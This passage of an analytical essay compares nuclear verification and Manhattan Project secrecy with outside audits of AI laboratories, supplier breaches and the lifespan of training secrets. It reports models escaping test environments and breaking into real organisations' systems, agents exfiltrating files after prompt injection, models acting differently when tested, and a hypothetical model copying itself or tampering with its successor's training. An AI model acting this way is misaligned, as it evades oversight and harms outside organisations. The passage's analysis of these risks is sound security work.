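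Critics doubt that this is enough. Rauf (2026) argues that the Australian and Brazilian programmes, and now one in South Korea, will exploit critical weaknesses in the non-proliferation treaty and its inspections. InDepthNews warns that whatever the agency accepts will become a precedent for other countries. The three governments say in *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) that the material will stay under IAEA oversight and that inspectors will verify at every stage that nobody has diverted it. That seems achievable for sealed units from a foreign supplier. The critics have a stronger case about countries that make their own fuel, because uranium there passes through more plants and inspectors have to measure it at each one.

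### How an instrument can report only pass or fail

An inspector who visits a warhead store wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead rather than a decoy. Measuring its radiation would show this, but a full measurement would also reveal details of the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only the result. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. In an exercise with a mock weapon, Norway played the country with nuclear weapons and Britain supplied the inspectors.

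A test with such a barrier could go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on one question, such as whether the container holds plutonium with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which is typical of weapons.
2. They build several identical instruments from simple parts, using a design that both have checked.
3. The inspector picks one instrument at random for the test and another to take home and dismantle.
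4. Both sides try the first instrument on samples that should pass and samples that should fail.
5. The host places the closed container in front of the detector.
6. The instrument analyses the radiation, shows a green or red light and erases the data.
7. The inspector puts a seal on the container in order to recognise it later, when the host dismantles the warhead.

The instruments are chosen at random because neither side trusts the other. A host who rigged every instrument to show green would risk discovery when the inspector took one apart, while rigging only one of ten would leave a 10 per cent chance that the inspector used it for the test. The host keeps the instrument used for the measurement, in case someone has hidden a memory chip in it.

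Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if the inspector is free to change the question. Suppose the plutonium in a warhead weighs between 0 and 8 kilograms. An inspector could ask whether it weighs more than 4 kilograms, then, depending on the answer, whether it weighs more than 2 or 6, halving the range each time. Ten answers would give the weight to within 8 grams. The two sides therefore have to fix the question in advance.

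The instrument also briefly holds the secret measurement. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a test that never records that measurement. The test compares an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one the inspector has picked from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through each object into a set of detectors. Before the test, the host loads each detector with just enough counts, out of the inspector's sight, that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total.

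Suppose that figure is 10,000. If a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector and 7,000 to another, the host preloads the detectors with 7,000 and 3,000 counts respectively. After the test both read about 10,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If some of the plutonium is missing and 3,500 neutrons reach the first detector, it reads about 10,500. Chance typically shifts such a count by only about 100, the square root of 10,000, so the inspector would notice the extra 500.

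A dishonest host could load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. The host therefore prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the object under test. A doctored set has a one in two chance of ending up behind the wrong object and exposing the fraud. Over ten rounds, the chance that the fraud goes undetected is 1 in 1,024. Philippe and colleagues showed in 2016 that the comparison works with small metal cubes in place of warheads.

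### What METR saw at Anthropic

AI laboratories have so far relied on trusted people to do what the information barrier does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and desks.

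METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

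METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this conclusion but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As with a warhead test, the public gets the answer but not the measurement. Here, however, people at METR saw the measurement, so readers have to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic has to trust its discretion. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Without that right, readers could mistake a heavily cut report for a complete one.

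An earlier document shows what an outside reader can add. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read an unpublished version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. Still, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence may well have been accurate, but "roughly two" would have left readers with a different impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

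Companies have removed much less from other assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from a few cases noted in the report. That report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers, while the autumn assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which depends on figures that competitors would like to have. This probably explains most of the difference, although a company could also cite commercial secrecy to cut something embarrassing. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in March 2026, it read the uncut original and judged the extent of the cuts and the reasons given for them (METR, 2026).

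### Narrower access at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

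Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

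These terms control what Apollo publishes, but they would not stop a dishonest evaluator from privately repeating a conversation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists other protections for the evaluators themselves, including a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might not be able to reach a conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). If Meinke is right, the loss is serious. For example, if a fault were equally likely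 to arise in any of ten parts of training, an evaluator who could examine only one part would examine the wrong one nine times out of ten.

### What an auditor has to see

More outsiders will soon need access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with the White House in September. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

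How much of the secret these auditors need depends on what they have to judge.

| Question | What the auditor needs | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with a dangerous task? | Use of the model with its safeguards off | The weights and the training methods |
| Could an intruder copy the weights? | Access lists, logs, network plans and permission to attempt a break-in | The weights and the training methods |
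| Did training encourage deception? | Training records, earlier versions of the model and its written reasoning | The weight files and methods that do not affect behaviour |
| How much is AI speeding up research? | Results, computing power, staffing and use of AI over several years | The details of individual methods |

The security of the weights is the easiest of these to check without learning the secret, because an auditor can test the access controls without seeing the weights themselves. Some checks have pass-or-fail answers. For example, a program could compare the live list of accounts that can copy the weights with RAND's limit of 20 people and report only whether the company meets it. As with the submarine reactors, the auditor would also have to check that nothing bypassed the count, such as a backup server missing from the list. Anthropic objected that RAND had judged its security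 without access to its internal systems, so an audit of this kind could settle whether the company has reached security level 3.

The auditor's notes would be a new secret to protect, because a list of a laboratory's weaknesses would help an attacker. A company could publish the security level it had reached and keep the list private until it had fixed the weaknesses.

Judging a model's behaviour is harder from behind a barrier. Two governments can define weapons-grade plutonium in advance, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is trustworthy, so an evaluator has to be free to follow up whatever looks odd. Testing the finished model is not enough, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally before release. Many risks also depend on the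 company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

An auditor of a model's behaviour therefore needs to see a good deal of training know-how. A company can reduce the exposure by letting the auditor search training records on the company's computers and take away only the findings. It can also remove details that do not affect the model's behaviour, such as a method that only makes training cheaper. But the company then decides what is relevant, so the auditor needs a way to check that decision, perhaps by picking a few withheld records at random and reading them in full.

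### Evaluators as targets

Evaluators with this much access are integrators. In the earlier example of an organisation with ten integrators, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of recruitment, adding six evaluators would raise the chance of losing everything from 2.0 to 3.2 per cent. Evaluators may also work for several competing laboratories. If the same six people had full access to four companies, the chance that recruited evaluators could expose all four would be 1.2 per cent. With a separate team of six for each company, it would be about 2 in 100 million, again assuming independent recruitment.

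At METR, only the researchers working on a particular evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where both people know what it is. The organisation sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and has new staff practise answering awkward questions. It also warns them about less obvious leaks. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a room, and confirming that METR has no access to one model makes it easier to guess which one it does have.

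Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026 someone stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it counted both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Neither incident is publicly known to have involved a state.

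An evaluator can also lose control of the model it is testing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of real organisations. The Record attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, that left the test machines connected to the internet. The models' instructions described the environment as simulated and without internet access. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that the earliest incident dated from April and that neither company knew about the connection until extra monitoring revealed it. The machines were separate from Anthropic's internal systems and customer data, so the mistake did not expose the company's own secrets.

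### Suppliers and their suppliers

Flaws in a supplier's software can give intruders a way into a laboratory even if the supplier never visits it. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's systems by exploiting flaws in business software that the company uses (Tangermann 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The agents reportedly found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

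Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen some meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and messages on Slack, its internal chat system, but said that nobody had reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral, a security startup, has a reason to exaggerate the intrusion and Anthropic has a reason to play it down, so the facts that both accept are the most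 useful.

Those facts suggest that keeping the weights separate from ordinary office systems helped protect them, though it is unclear how hard Cathedral tried to reach them. Know-how appears less secure, because researchers discuss their methods in chat messages. Personnel records would also interest a foreign intelligence service, which could use researchers' pay and hiring offers to guess who has the most valuable knowledge and who might feel underpaid.

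Data contractors can also give outsiders a route to a developer's models. Mercor recruits specialists who produce and grade training data for AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces a breach at Mercor to an earlier one at LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to different AI models. LiteLLM had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from its supplier Delve. Information from the Mercor breach helped outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. Access to a model gives outsiders much less than its weights would, but Anthropic's restriction depended partly on firms two or three steps away. Some developers were reconsidering their contracts with Mercor.

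The number of suppliers matters as much as the quality of each one. If a laboratory has 100 suppliers and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 63 per cent. The US Navy requires every subcontractor that receives a drawing to follow its security rules, but a laboratory can hardly impose a contract on everyone who contributes to free software. The laboratory has more control over what each supplier holds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce checks on suppliers at ISL3, and at the highest levels they also divide the supply chain into compartments.

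### AI agents that can read every compartment

An AI agent can undo compartments without anyone breaking a rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want compartments to reduce the number of places where an insight is stored and the number of people who know all of it. An internal assistant that searches every team's files works against both aims.

In the RAND example, Dr Chen on the data team needed permission to get even a summary of the training team's recipe. Suppose the company gives its staff an assistant that can search the whole codebase through the assistant's own account. If Dr Chen asks why the latest model needed so little computing power, the assistant could find the answer in the training team's files and explain it to her without her opening a forbidden file. The access log would show only that the assistant had read some documents, which is routine. Someone who had stolen her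 password could get the same explanation.

The usual remedy is to make the assistant search with the permissions of the person asking, so that when Dr Chen uses it, it can find only files she could open herself. This leaves three problems. If the company has trained the assistant on internal documents, its weights partly contain their contents, and access lists don't restrict what it has learned. The assistant may also combine many permitted fragments to reveal something that no single file does, which the Navy fears a patient analyst could do, and it may take only seconds. Its stored conversations also become a new collection of secrets that needs the same protection as the files. A stricter solution is to run a separate assistant for each compartment, with no shared memory or training.

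AI agents that can take actions carry a further risk, because someone can hide instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. An agent that follows them might copy a confidential file to an outside address. Like a careless employee, it can leak secrets without being disloyal. Apollo Research also considers whether a model with aims of its own could run unauthorised copies of itself inside a company or tamper with the training of its successor.

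Restricting what agents can read would slow a laboratory somewhat. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and an agent that can see the whole codebase is better at finding the cause of a fault than one that can see a tenth of it. A company could give agents wide access to ordinary code and keep them out of the few compartments that matter most. To do that, it would have to know where its most valuable methods are written down, including copies in old chat messages.

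Requiring a second approval also helps less with agents than with people. Suppose a malicious document has a 5 per cent chance of deceiving an agent into approving a transfer. If two agents failed independently, both would approve it 0.25 per cent of the time. If both run on the same model, whatever deceives the first will probably deceive the second, and the chance stays close to 5 per cent. A company that wants an effective two-person rule for transfers between compartments therefore needs at least one human approver.

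## What secrecy costs and how much time it buys

Requiring a person to approve every transfer between compartments slows honest work as well as theft, and people cannot notice a danger described in a file they aren't allowed to open. People on the Manhattan Project ran into both problems. How much a project should tolerate these problems depends partly on how long its secrets stay valuable, and a reactor design stays valuable far longer than most AI training methods.

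### Uranium on both sides of a wall

Staff at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, did not know that too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how the danger came to light. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to visit because Oak Ridge kept measuring its uranium-235 wrongly, even with written instructions. The Army first refused because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified, and when they saw no reason not to, he asked whether it would explode.

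The Army had considered the risk. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Feynman estimated that a reaction in water needs only about a hundredth as much material. The radiation from such a reaction could kill the people nearby, though the reaction would not destroy a city.

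Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results there. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stock of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two stores that were safe separately might not have been safe together.

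A colonel sent word that Feynman should tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Once the staff knew the physics, they formed groups to make their own calculations. They also redesigned the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up.

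Feynman told this story decades later and is its hero, so some details may be exaggerated. But the physics he explained was elementary by Los Alamos standards, and the Army could have shared it without revealing how to build a bomb. It had not done so because nobody who understood neutrons had seen the plant, and its operators did not know there was anything to ask.

Feynman also took over a group at Los Alamos that calculated the energy of the explosion on IBM punched-card machines. The Army had chosen its members for their engineering ability but told them nothing about the purpose of the work, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the purpose to them, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Some of that gain came from replacing a supervisor who had neglected the group and from learning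 to run several problems at once. But the members devised many of the improvements themselves, and they could judge a result better once they knew what the numbers meant.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, thought that compartments had delayed the whole project. After the war he told a committee of Congress that they had kept scientists from realising that enough uranium-235 for bombs could be produced, since the two facts someone needed to put together were in different compartments. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said, in testimony that the National Counterintelligence Center reprints. If he meant the bomb itself, the first test would have been in January 1944 instead of July 1945. He also thought the policy had not kept secrets very well, because important matters gradually leaked through anyway.

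Szilard wanted the project kept secret from outsiders but wanted the people working on it to share information freely with each other. In 1939 he was one of the refugee physicists who urged colleagues to stop publishing research on uranium fission.

His figure of 18 months is hard to test. The oversight he described seems to date from before 1942, when civilian committees ran the work under their own strict rules on sharing. General Groves took over in 1942, so he probably did not cause it. An earlier insight would have saved the full 18 months only if industry could have built the plants that much sooner. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components.

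The project lost at least one able scientist because of the policy. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, having decided he would be more useful to the war effort at his old employer, Westinghouse. He compared working under the rules to doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back".

Groves believed that indecision caused more delay than compartments did. In his memoir he argued that need-to-know had made the project more efficient, because it kept people at their own work. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he described finding four or five competing proposals for cooling a reactor on his first visit to Chicago and striking out all but two in about an hour. He favoured helium. DuPont, the company that built the production reactors, later investigated and went back to water, so his quick decision had favoured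 the wrong coolant.

His other example is better. The plutonium bomb needed more reliable detonators, and Groves gave the job to DuPont's ordinary explosives department as a confidential task, without letting its staff in on the secret. By his account, their improved detonator cut the chance that faulty detonators would make the bomb fail from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000.

DuPont's engineers could work without knowing about the bomb because someone could tell them exactly what the detonator had to do. Nobody could have given similar instructions for producing the insight that Szilard said was missing, because nobody knew which facts belonged together. Dividing work does little harm when a manager can specify each part in advance, but it does a great deal when the task is to find out what the parts are. In an AI laboratory, running a data centre is mostly the first sort of work, while looking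 for a better way to train models is much closer to the second.

### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted on protecting AI training methods had a similar argument. They largely agreed on basic security, which interferes little with daily work. At level 3 of RAND's five-level scale, staff begin to notice the restrictions. At levels 4 and 5, the company may require them to report personal relationships, submit social media posts for review, give up most foreign travel and perhaps live on site.

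Measures of this kind were highly controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company.

People can agree on that much and still reach opposite conclusions, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft of its methods would cut the lead to two months. Without strict compartments, the chance of such a theft over a year is 50 per cent, and the lead at the end of the year averages four months. With them, the chance is 20 per cent and the average lead is 5.2 months, a gain of 1.2 months. But a laboratory that works 10 per cent more slowly also loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. The compartments are therefore worth having only if they slow research by less than 10 per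 cent, so someone who expects a 5 per cent slowdown will disagree about them with someone who expects 20 per cent.

Nobody seems to have measured how much secrecy slows an AI laboratory. The experience of Feynman's computing group suggests the slowdown could be large for people who do not know what their work is for. It is presumably smaller for a researcher who understands the goal but has to wait two days for a file.

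The experts also disagreed about physical protection, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered it essential against a state. Each group may have been generalising from the attacks it knew. Former intelligence officers are more likely to have seen a hidden microphone work, but that does not show how often a foreign service would go to such trouble for an AI method.

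Strict rules can also create safety problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that operational restrictions at level 5 allow no exceptions, even when systems are down or something critical has gone wrong. At Oak Ridge, the danger came to light because the Army made an exception for Segrè, and a colonel made another that improved safety at the plant.

### Who can report a danger

Compartments can hide a risk from the people whose job is to find it. If a laboratory has ten compartments and a safety researcher can see five of them, the researcher can compare only 10 of the 45 possible pairs. A hazard that arises from two harmless-looking parts in different compartments will usually be in one of the other 35. The public sees even less and has to rely on what the laboratory chooses to release.

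Secrecy can also help officials withhold information and avoid scrutiny. British scientists who came to America in 1942 to work on the Manhattan Project soon found that their hosts used compartmentalisation as an excuse for not sharing information. Most members of Congress could not question the project because they did not know it existed.

Defenders of compartments can answer that secrecy and accountability are compatible, as long as staff have a protected way to report problems and cleared reviewers can see everything. RAND's scale includes whistleblower protection as early as level 2. Groves also had something like a reporting channel, since he told everyone on the project to telephone him directly if they thought anything would delay the bomb by even a day.

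But a reporting channel is useful only to people who know they have something to report. The workers with the tank of uranium solution could have telephoned Groves, but it would not have occurred to them. A cleared reviewer who understands the hazard and walks through the whole plant can find what they would miss.

Such reviewers are integrators, so each one adds a little to the risk of losing everything. That risk seems worth taking if they are likely to find a serious fault.

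Who receives the report also matters. In the summer of 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first making the surrender terms public. He gave it to Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not send it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it.

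Groves was a poor judge of whether Szilard deserved a hearing. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, says Groves saw him as troublesome at best and possibly as an enemy agent. The petition might not have changed Truman's mind, but the person it opposed should not have been able to delay it. A reporting channel needs at least one route around the project's managers.

### OpenAI and its three researchers

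In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what the researchers had shared.

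The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

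Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone can share information for a good reason and still break a rule, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders cannot tell what happened because OpenAI presumably wants to keep the evidence that would settle it confidential. An independent reviewer with access to the messages could compare them with the policy and publish a conclusion without disclosing their contents.

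Clearer rules might have prevented the dispute. Some scientists found the 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos too strict, but it specified whom they could talk to and about what. An employee whose job is to inform an outside evaluator needs written rules that are at least as specific.

The effect on other staff could matter more than who was right. Suppose five people know about a fault in a model and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 83 per cent. If fear lowers each person's chance to 10 per cent, that figure falls to 41 per cent. If compartments also reduce the number who know from five to two, it falls to 19 per cent. A laboratory that divides its knowledge more finely therefore has to work harder to convince those who do know that they can safely speak.

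### How long a secret stays valuable

A submarine's reactor design is useful to an adversary for as long as the submarine is in service, and the Navy cannot easily replace the reactor in a finished hull. A Virginia-class boat is planned to serve for 33 years. If a foreign navy learned in the first year what noise the boat's pumps make, it could use that knowledge for the next 32.

AI methods age much faster. At the pace RAND cites for 2012 to 2023, when computing needs halved about every eight months, a method that doubled efficiency was worth about eight months, because by then a rival without it would on average have reached the same efficiency through other improvements. If *h* is the halving time and a method makes training *k* times as efficient, then:

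time gained = *h* × log₂ *k*

The table compares the historical pace with one twice as fast.

| Gain from the secret method | Time gained if costs halve every 8 months | Time gained if costs halve every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent more efficient | 5 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Twice as efficient | 8 months | 4 months |
| Ten times as efficient | 27 months | 13 months |

The faster pace may be closer to the present one, if efficiency gains have sped up as much as METR estimated for Anthropic's models in autumn 2026. METR estimated a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, which would make a doubling worth about six months at the low end of that range and under three months at the high end. This conversion is rough because METR measured what the models could do rather than how much computing power they needed.

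A rival can also buy more computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods have multiplied the effective computing power behind frontier models about threefold a year, while larger training runs have multiplied it fivefold. Together they multiply it about fifteenfold a year, doubling it about every three months. A rival that cannot get enough chips would need longer, which makes stolen methods more valuable to it.

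These are averages, and some methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks while others might do so for years. A secret can also end early because a rival discovers it independently, which security cannot prevent. Suppose a rival would take 12 months on average to discover a method independently, and the method would take 24 months on average to leak. If the likelihood of each event stays constant over time, the secret lasts eight months on average. Halving the rate of leaks extends this to 9.6 months, and perfect security extends it to 12.

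For a reactor design, the corresponding averages might be 20 years for independent discovery and 10 years for a leak. Halving the rate of leaks would then extend the secret's life from 6.7 years to 10, whereas the same improvement in security adds less than two months for the AI method.

The gap between American and Chinese developers also indicates how long a lead lasts. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek published a competitive model, R1, in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. Despite the secrecy around o1, OpenAI's lead lasted only about four months after the release.

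US security agencies say that Moonshot AI distilled Claude Fable 5. The distillation suggests that Chinese developers were still months rather than years behind American companies in 2026, but it does not show how long the lag would be if those companies prevented both theft and distillation.

### The case for protecting a few months

A lead of a few months can be very useful if the leader has something urgent to do with it. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, and their operators need three months to fix the flaws. If secrecy keeps rivals four months behind instead of two, the operators finish a month before rivals have such a model, rather than being exposed for a month. A developer with a comfortable lead can also delay a release for testing without worrying that a less careful company will overtake it.

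Faster progress shortens the time a secret stays useful, but it also makes each month of secrecy more valuable. If a laboratory improves its models twice as fast as before, a six-month lead contains as much progress as a one-year lead used to.

A thief may also take more than one method. A method that makes training 10 per cent more efficient is worth about five weeks at the historical pace. Ten such methods, if their effects multiply, make training 2.6 times as efficient, which is worth about 11 months. This is a good argument for compartments in particular, because a company can accept losing one modest method much more easily than losing its whole collection.

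Some methods may deserve protection even if they give a company little lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that techniques for improving a finished model are often cheap and simple to apply. A small group could use them to make a freely available model more capable, possibly in dangerous ways, without paying to train its own.

### The case for openness

The same short lifetimes can also support an argument for openness. A method may stay valuable for only four to eight months, but reorganising a company to protect such methods burdens it every year. The company has to build separate facilities and accept slower work, and it may lose people like Condon who could do better research elsewhere. If rivals will soon find the method anyway, the company gains little from keeping it secret.

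Openness also lets more people find mistakes and improve on an idea, as the Oak Ridge staff did once they understood neutrons. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein says scientists on the bomb project feared that secrecy would "gut the scientific process" but were also desperately afraid of what might happen if the information spread.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, although it would have been well worth stealing if they had kept it secret. Other developers could then use it to make their models more helpful and better at doing what people wanted. Without publication, the public might have had to live with worse-behaved models from those developers.

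This argument is strongest for methods that make models safer, because society benefits when careless developers use them too. It is weaker for methods that mainly make models more capable, because publishing those helps not only hospitals and universities but also any military or criminal group with enough computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question highly contested and think the answer may change as AI systems gain new abilities.

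A company can set different secrecy policies for different kinds of knowledge. It could publish safety methods promptly, keep dangerous methods closed for as long as they remain dangerous, and give the compartment for an ordinary efficiency method an expiry date from the start. After eight months, for example, the compartment's owner would have to either show that rivals still lacked the method or open the files to the rest of the staff.
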